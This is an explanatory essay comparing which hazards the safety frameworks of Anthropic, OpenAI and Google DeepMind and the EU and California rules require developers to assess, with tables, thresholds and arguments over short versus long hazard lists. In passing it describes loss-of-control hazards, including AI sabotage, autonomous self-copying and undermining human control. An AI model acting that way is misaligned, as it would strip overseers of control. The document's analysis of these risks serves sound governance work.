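# How AI Developers and Regulators Disagree About Which Hazards a Safety Framework Must Address

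## What a safety framework is and why its list of hazards matters

A safety framework is a document in which a company that develops advanced AI models sets out which severe risks it assesses, when it considers a risk too high, and what it will then do. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. The European Union and California have since created legal duties concerning them.

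Companies and governments disagree about what safety frameworks have to cover. A hazard is a kind of harm that a model could cause or enable, such as a cyberattack or mass manipulation, and the scope of a framework or law is the set of hazards it obliges a developer to assess. Most developers concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. The EU adds large-scale manipulation in its rules and asks developers to consider further harms, including discrimination. The list of hazards matters because every later step in a framework starts from it.

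### One hazard from start to finish

Biological weapons are a convenient example because they appear in nearly every framework. The developer first identifies the hazard by deciding that it belongs on its list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives four features that make a hazard suitable, and an engineered epidemic has all of them. The model must add to the danger that search engines and other existing tools already pose, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and the harm could happen suddenly or be irreversible.

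The next step is threat modelling, a method that developers borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts ask who might misuse the model, what they would be trying to do and which tasks they would have to complete. This turns a hazard such as "a biological attack" into something specific enough to test. In one scenario in Meta's framework, for instance, small groups with low or moderate skill reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures.

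The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that also evaluates models, reproduces the wording of each company's thresholds. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a "High" model, and as early as development for a "Critical" one.

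Then the developer tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can, because underestimating its abilities could let a dangerous model pass.

If the model has crossed the threshold, or may have, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, limit access to vetted users, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. All of these measures take resources. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that when an OpenAI model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks in 2026, the company introduced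 monitoring that added about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help, but doubt was enough to prompt the safeguards because the hazard already had a threshold and a set of tests.

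The last step is reporting. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires a developer to send the regulator a report before putting a model on the market. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

### A hazard left off the list

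The Code's wording also shows why the first step, identifying hazards, matters so much. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with the most advanced models, requires a developer to write scenarios for "each identified systemic risk", analyse it and set acceptance criteria for it. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. If a developer has not identified a hazard, it does not have to write a scenario, run a test or set a threshold for it. No result can then trigger a safeguard or delay the release, and the report to the regulator does not cover the hazard. The release goes ahead just as it would if the developer had examined the hazard and found it negligible.

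*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about risk management in general. The planning stage, when an organisation sets its scope, determines which impacts get attention, whom it consults, what tools it uses and how it measures success.

A hazard left off the list can still be identified and added later. The Code requires developers to do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and to take account of incidents and near misses. Company frameworks commit to less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria for SaferAI, a non-profit, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, and staff may well do more in practice, but outsiders can hold a company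 only to what it has put in writing.

A company may still address a hazard that its framework leaves out, since many developers, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, have broader policies for a wide range of risks. The framework adds to these policies by setting thresholds at which the developer may have to restrict a model or stop work on it. However, adding a hazard to the list does not automatically make the later steps work. Capability thresholds suit biological weapons because so much depends on what the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues judge them a poor fit for risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. Whether a model discriminates in hiring, for example, depends heavily on who uses it, for which decision and with what checks. The Code names four hazards that every signatory must assess, and for any others it lets a developer use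 different acceptance criteria where capability levels are unsuitable.

### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic released the first version of its own that September and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was the first company to publish one. The UK government also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the international AI Safety Summit it hosted that November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework late in the year.

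Only a few companies had safety frameworks before May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a second summit, in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

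The commitments do not define "severe risks". They prescribe a process in some detail but let each company choose which risks to apply it to. Governments went slightly further in a separate statement, in which 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds and, according to the UK government, gave help with building biological and chemical weapons as one example. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies, all different from one another.

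A company could revise a voluntary policy whenever it liked, and some did so often. Anthropic went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in under three years. Those choices now have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and providers that sign the Code meet them partly by adopting a framework and giving the regulator an unredacted copy. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) directly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that deals with "catastrophic risk", the statute's term for mass casualties or very large damage arising from listed causes. Stelling and colleagues note that fines run up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

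### Who takes part

Developers write the frameworks, run most of the tests and know the most about their models. Their frameworks differ in which hazards they address, and only a minority cover manipulation or discrimination.

Lawmakers define the categories that frameworks must address, and they can add new ones. For example, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026, an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that autonomously builds more powerful successors.

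The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises providers under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request corrective measures and impose fines, as Gao (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models just before enforcement began. A year earlier, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in the office's safety unit. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that providers still partly define what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. The office therefore has little power over the definitions it enforces against,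 and more staff would not change that.

In California, the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents.

Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models but mostly have no rules of their own to enforce, so they influence developers through the evidence they produce. Under the Code, a developer listing possible risks must take into account relevant information from the international network of these institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose.

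Civil society ranges from technical groups such as METR and SaferAI to organisations that represent people affected by AI systems. Many of these groups commented on drafts of the Code. They have less influence inside companies. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for involving affected people when an organisation sets its scope remain limited or little used.

### Four kinds of disagreement

When these parties argue over whether a hazard belongs in a framework, they may be arguing about quite different things.

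Some disagreements are about facts, especially what models can do and how much difference they make. One such question is whether a current model would really help a novice produce a pathogen. Because capabilities advance faster than good evidence arrives, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed.

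Other disagreements are about what the law means. The AI Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to the most advanced capabilities, and the people who led the drafting of the Code treated that requirement as the core of the definition. Much weaker models also produce discriminatory output, so lawyers can agree on everything a model does and still dispute whether such output meets the requirement. More testing would show how weak and strong models compare, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference the word "specific" requires.

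A third group of disagreements is about who is responsible for preventing harm. If a company builds a companionship app on another firm's model and a user comes to harm, the model maker, the app builder and the platform that distributes the app can each argue that prevention was mainly somebody else's job. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments place duties on developers, services that host models, those who deploy them and users, each for the systems they control. Dividing duties this way is hard because the same firm often fills several of these roles and others adapt its models for new purposes.

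The remaining source of disagreement is priorities. Two people may accept that a model could slightly skew millions of hiring decisions, and that it has a small chance of helping to start an epidemic, and still disagree about which risk deserves the testers' time. Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition covered. They left those harms to other assessments and did not conclude that they were unreal.

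In practice the parties often mix the four together and seldom say which one they mean. A developer that leaves manipulation out of its framework might doubt that models persuade people any better than existing propaganda. It might instead think that the law doesn't cover the hazard, or that social media platforms are better placed to deal with it. Or it might accept that the hazard is real, covered by the law and its own responsibility, but still rank it below biological weapons. An experiment on persuasion could change the mind of a developer with the first reason, but it wouldn't address the other three.

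## What company frameworks and laws list, compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published or revised a safety framework in 2026. These frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice all commit developers to assess biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. On every other hazard in the table below, at least one text differs from the rest.

### The documents in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, from April. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The existing text still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to rate the company's model Astra, the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

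Two of these companies have a second document for their legal duties. Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) restates the EU Code's definitions of the four hazards that every signatory must assess. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer that wants to follow the Code.

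In the table, "required" means the document commits the developer to assess the hazard. "Optional" means the developer has to decide whether the hazard deserves assessment. "Exploratory" means the developer names the hazard but calls its own approach provisional, and "absent" means the hazard has no category or threshold of its own. The column for Anthropic's compliance framework follows the summary Anthropic published in July 2026.

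| Hazard | Anthropic, voluntary policy | Anthropic, compliance framework | OpenAI, governance framework | Google DeepMind, single framework | EU Code, after METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Required | Required, without a threshold of its own | Required | Required |
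| Cyberattacks | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required, most levels exploratory | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Absent | Required, within loss of control | Required | Required, within loss of control |
| Manipulation | Absent | Required | Exploratory | Exploratory | Required |
| Discrimination | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |
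| Mental health | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Sexual-abuse imagery | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |

Companies and the EU differ most on the last three rows. These hazards are optional under the Code because, in an open-ended step, the developer reviews risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then selects some for analysis. In METR's version, the selection depends on whether the risk stems from the model's advanced capabilities and whether it could have a significant impact at scale. It also depends on how quickly the harm would arrive, whether anyone could repair it and whether it could cause further harms. A developer can consider discrimination, conclude that it fails one of these tests, and leave it out of the analysis.

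California's SB 53 is harder to apply to harms to people's rights, because it covers mass casualties and very large damage, and a model that slightly skews hiring decisions causes neither. So the two regulators agree that weapons belong on the list but disagree about whether harm to people's rights can.

They seem to differ on manipulation too. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced its compliance framework and listed cyberattacks, CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), AI sabotage and loss of control. Its July 2026 summary adds harmful manipulation to that list. The addition most likely comes from the EU Code, which requires it, but the December announcement dealt mainly with California and may have left out a part of the framework that Californian readers did not need.

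### One label, several tests

The companies may be testing for different things even where the table shows agreement. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's threshold is significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI also considers novices, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers people or groups with low to medium resources, and asks whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

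For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the model with the best AI models of 2023, so help that those models already gave doesn't count towards this threshold, though it does count towards Google DeepMind's.

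A company can list a hazard without having a test for it, as OpenAI does with nuclear weapons. Its category covers all CBRN threats, but its higher risk levels mention only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI's reasons are that much of the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It plans to keep working on the question with national security officials.

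The Code, Google DeepMind and OpenAI define manipulation differently. The Code's definition covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Google DeepMind's threshold concerns a model that substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

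A network of fake accounts that posts text written by a model fits the definitions of OpenAI and the EU, but it appears to fall outside Google DeepMind's threshold because the readers never talk to the model. A chatbot that gradually talks a finance minister into a disastrous decision fits the EU's definition and probably Google DeepMind's, but it is unlike any of OpenAI's examples. Both companies say their approach is exploratory because research into the hazard is at an early stage, but they define the hazard somewhat differently.

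Loss of control raises a similar problem. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind begins to track the hazard when it "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls this definition notably vague and notes that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had met it.

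### Automated AI research

Developers sometimes single out hazards that regulators do not. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have separate thresholds for AI systems that speed up or take over the work of building better AI. The EU Code mentions this only as one of many possible sources of loss of control. In the United States, the revised FRONTIER Act would make it a separate category, but it is still a bill.

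The companies care about automated research mainly because it could make every other hazard worse. Anthropic argues that automated research could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Google DeepMind worries that it could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. It recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach its automated research thresholds than for those that reach its thresholds for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

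Google DeepMind has two such thresholds. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can do all the work of any Google research team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

There are also two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as twice the normal rate. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold improvement. Two normal years give an 81-fold improvement, so progress has doubled when that much happens in one year.

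To meet Anthropic's threshold, the rate of progress must be double what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic settled a disputed case by deciding that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if the company believes progress would be far slower without AI tools.

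Anthropic has since concluded that it has met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest released model that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the documentation concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

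Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR had reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that the company's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The November conclusion rests on forecasts, and the filing omits which future models Anthropic means and how much acceleration it expects from them.

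Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned from a document written for investors that Anthropic had met one of its most serious thresholds.

### Why two companies keep two documents

In its voluntary policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Where a law such as SB 53 sets its own definition, Anthropic addresses that definition in a separate document.

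OpenAI has a similar arrangement. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it doesn't depend on the computing power thresholds that determine which models the laws cover.

Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legal compliance document has an advantage for anyone who wants developers to do more than the law requires. A company can change its voluntary policy as it learns, without checking whether each sentence still satisfies regulators in California and the EU. The legal document can still cover hazards that the company would not have chosen to include.

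But the separation makes it harder to tell which promises bind the company. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the document that California requires it to publish. SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its published framework, so it is unclear whether California could penalise OpenAI for departing only from the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's two lists overlap, but cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation appear only in its compliance framework. Automated AI research, on which Anthropic says it has met a threshold, appears in its voluntary policy but not in its summary of the compliance framework.

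Anthropic's voluntary policy has also become less binding. Until February 2026, the company promised safeguards that would reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead. For automated AI research, its own plan includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use the models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

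A company may consider a hazard important even if its voluntary policy omits it. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, but in June 2026 the company proposed a law that would require the most advanced developers to test for four kinds of risk, including offensive cyber operations, biological weapons and loss of control (Anthropic, 2026). Its 2025 outline for a federal law mentioned CBRN harms and "misaligned model autonomy" as examples of serious risks, but not cyberattacks.

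Google DeepMind has kept a single framework. The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomes this and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate theirs. Google DeepMind's framework partly supports this argument, because it lists manipulation, which the EU requires, alongside the hazards the company already tracked. However, a single framework does not necessarily cover more hazards. Google DeepMind's covers the four that the Code requires and adds thresholds for automated research, but it includes none of the hazards that the Code makes optional.

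### How OpenAI joins two legal definitions

OpenAI's governance framework uses one definition to meet the requirements of both California and the EU. It uses the word "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks of Californian law and the systemic risks of EU law. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models, "including" the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

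The figures come from California's law, SB 53, which Anthropic cites as an example of a law with specific thresholds. The EU's definition has no numbers and refers to large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Combining the two raises the question of whether OpenAI has applied a Californian minimum to the European concept.

Read literally, OpenAI's definition does not make the figures a minimum. The word "including" makes them one example of severe harm. OpenAI's list confirms this reading, because it contains election interference. A campaign that swung an election might kill nobody and destroy no property, and it would unfold over weeks or months rather than in one incident, so a minimum would have kept such campaigns off the list.

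Still, the figures make only half of the definition precise. An analyst at OpenAI can judge whether a cyberattack would be severe enough by estimating the deaths and the damage. For harm to fundamental rights or to democracy, the only criterion is the word "severe". The numerical test also requires a single incident, so it can't be used for harms that build up gradually. If a model put applicants from one ethnic group at a small disadvantage in millions of hiring decisions, there would be no one incident to measure. The EU's definition could in principle cover that case if the harm met its other conditions. Under OpenAI's definition, someone would have to argue for including it without a numerical threshold, alongside hazards that have one.

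Combining the laws also affected the categories. OpenAI's description of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. METR's restatement of the Code has no such clause, so OpenAI's definition is wider here, and the addition presumably comes from California. For manipulation, the Code covers the distortion of "behaviour or beliefs", while OpenAI mentions only behaviour. This may just be loose drafting, since OpenAI's examples include campaigns to manipulate public opinion. If the omission is deliberate, a campaign that changed what millions of people believed, but not yet what they did, would count under the Code and might not count under OpenAI's framework.

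### How twelve frameworks scored

OpenAI's figures are unusual in giving outsiders something to measure. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks in their December 2025 assessment scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions, numerical or descriptive.

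In the 2026 revision of its safety framework, Google DeepMind added a level for CBRN weapons below the existing one. The new level covers "significant but not severe" harm, and the existing one covers severe harm. The GovAI reviewer notes that the company does not explain how to tell them apart in practice.

The near-zero scores for finding previously unknown risks reflect how companies build their lists of hazards. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and do not define a process for detecting new threats. Google DeepMind, for example, reviews its framework at least once a year, draws on internal expertise and outside research, and may update its list during the review. But its latest text doesn't specify what sort of finding would put a new hazard on the list. Even if an outside researcher produced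 strong evidence of a danger that nobody had considered, the framework would let the company choose whether to add it.

The assessment also makes some of the agreement in the table less meaningful. All the documents in the table include loss of control, but Stelling and colleagues judged the safeguards against it vastly underdeveloped, because companies typically described open research questions instead of measures. OpenAI still calls its risk levels for loss of control exploratory in its newer document, except those for AI self-improvement. Biological weapons and loss of control may both count as "required", but developers know much better how to address the first.

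It matters a lot whether a company justifies what it leaves out. OpenAI's explanation for leaving out nuclear weapons is a good one because a reader can dispute it point by point. Anthropic and Google DeepMind give more general reasons for their narrower focus. Anthropic cites its priorities and adds that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. Google DeepMind says that its wider safety practices address risks outside the framework. Both companies say where they address the remaining hazards, but these reasons don't explain why they think discrimination on a very large scale would fall short of severe harm.

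The fictional developer in METR's example framework publishes, with each model, the specific risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding them. A company that followed this practice and excluded discrimination would have to state whether it doubted the facts, read the law differently, held someone else responsible or ranked other hazards higher.

### What the texts leave open about conduct

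Anthropic reports research on discriminatory outputs and the emotional effects of AI, and it assesses risks to child safety and elections, but its thresholds cover none of these areas. Its voluntary policy also leaves out cybersecurity, though the company blocks some cyber requests outright and lets security professionals apply for permission to make others.

OpenAI's document lists four hazards, apparently of equal standing, including manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks. But as of May 2026, OpenAI was estimating the probability and severity of harm only for the three other than manipulation. It was still developing a method for manipulation, and expected monitoring after release to be more useful than tests before it.

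Even a detailed commitment doesn't always determine whether a company will release a model. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, the company may consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If they do, it may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. The company could therefore treat two models with identical test results differently under the same framework, depending on what competitors had released.

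Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders comparing successive versions of a framework cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened promise unless the company publishes a log of changes with its reasons. Anthropic publishes one that goes back to 2023. It shows, for example, that in 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had come to think that the early levels of that ability did not warrant them. Readers would need evidence about the models, beyond what is in the log, to judge whether the company was right.

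Only people with access to a company can provide direct evidence of its conduct. Anthropic says it will commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewers will not assess whether those procedures kept the risks low.

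## The arguments for a short list and for a long one

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for what governments, above all the US federal government, should require of companies that build the most capable models. The rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three. Anthropic's reasons for choosing these risks amount to three tests. The potential harm must be severe and hard to reverse, and it must be plausible that frontier AI will enable it soon.

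Anthropic wants the law to cover the four risks, but its own two frameworks cover more, so a company can take a hazard seriously even if it opposes a statute about it.

### Putting irreversible harm first

A developer can correct a slightly biased model the next month, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen that a model has helped someone release. Anthropic notes that a released agent replicates, spreads and evolves without further effort from the attacker. Even a remote chance of such an event can outweigh a lot of ordinary harm. For example, a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills ten million people gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. If the epidemic happened, all ten million deaths would come together.

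OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Others accept this principle but set lower thresholds. Anthropic recommends a definition in line with California's, which starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

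Critics of short lists reply that a catastrophe can also build up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's main scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and rights violations wear down trust in institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, earlier disinformation turns people against one another, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A developer with a short list might have prevented the cyberattack but would not have examined the conditions that made it so destructive.

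This path is possible, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by saying that monitoring systems could, but concedes that they need a lot of development. Even so, Anthropic's list is vulnerable to the argument because it includes automated research as an amplifier of the other risks. If amplifiers belong on the list, then manipulation that leaves a population unwilling to believe health warnings during an epidemic might belong there too. Anthropic could answer that faster AI research amplifies the other dangers far more, but it would have to show that.

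Another objection is that measuring severity in deaths and dollars, which are easy to count, misses much of what happens to people who have little power to complain. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, point to racist and sexist output and to fake sexual images of children and adults, and stress that these harms are happening now. How hazards rank depends heavily on the measure used. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that crime, unreliable information and threats to critical systems cause the most pressure today, that harms to society and its institutions accumulate over time, and that catastrophic risks could have the gravest consequences.

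### What the newest models add

Frontier rules apply only to the most advanced models, so it seems natural to limit them to dangers that those models create. If a search engine or an old model that anyone can download gives the same help, restricting the newest model protects nobody. OpenAI calls this criterion "net new". A hazard meets it if the same kind of attacker could not have brought about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and for the same cost. Because scale and cost count, old kinds of harm can meet the criterion. Propaganda, for example, might qualify if a model could hold a personal conversation with each of ten million voters for the price of some computing time.

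Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, reply that older and smaller models also do large-scale damage. For instance, image models well behind the frontier produce fake nudes of real people, and ageing AI systems in banks cause recurring failures. Under a rule tied to the frontier, an existing model can also stop counting as a source of systemic risk when better models appear, even though people use it exactly as before. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good practical reasons to place duties only on some developers, such as sparing small firms or concentrating enforcement, but they argue that exempting the others does not show that their models do little harm. The same disagreement underlies the legal dispute over the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

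The choice of baseline matters too. A developer can compare its model with the tools available in a fixed year or with what its rivals offer today. The Frontier Model Forum admits that comparing with rivals may lead to "risk creep", in which each company adds a seemingly negligible danger to what is already available and the total keeps rising.

### Who else could deal with it

Supporters of a short list argue that a framework for model developers should cover only what those developers alone can prevent, and leave the rest to people who can see the harm. An employer that uses a model to sort job applications can see who applied, whom it rejected and why, while the model's developer sees at most some text. Discrimination law also already holds the employer responsible. Similarly, a social network can take down an abusive image, and the designer of a companionship app decides whether it sends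 midnight messages pressuring the user to return.

Anthropic proposes a short list of hazards for federal frontier rules, but its proposal does not require other harms to go unregulated. Congress would override state law only for the functions that a strong federal regime took over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. States could still legislate on everything else, and companies that complied with the federal rules could still be sued.

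Those who favor a long list reply that other laws leave gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, explicitly covers discrimination and harm to mental health, but its systemic-risk duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't cover a model that is not part of such a service. The AI Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, but Hacker and colleagues find that many ordinary uses of chatbots are not on it. If someone asks a stand-alone chatbot for advice every evening, that use may therefore be covered by neither the systemic-risk duties nor the high-risk rules.

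Some harms are also hard for anyone but the developer to prevent. Outside researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a large public training dataset, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that the researchers could find them only because the dataset was open. Most datasets are closed, so the developer is often the only one that can check and clean them. A widely used model can carry the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation at once, while each company that builds on it sees only its own results.

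These replies make a very strong case that developers have a duty to address abuse images in training data. The case is weaker for hiring, because an employer can test its own results, though it cannot tell whether many other employers are rejecting the same people.

### Attention and cost

Each risk on a list costs the developer money. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would have to describe how it evaluates each risk, run the tests, publish a summary, assess the remaining danger every six months and have an independent evaluator review the assessment. A fifth risk would add work at every stage, and much of it would fall to the same few specialists. If nobody has a good test for the new risk yet, the developer will produce only paperwork. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says the company did not push for binding rules in 2023 and 2024 partly because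 it feared "low-value compliance requirements" that missed the most important dangers. Legal scholars have made a similar complaint about the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues report that some call its systemic risk duties "risk theatre", because they could give an appearance of control while the risks themselves are still uncertain.

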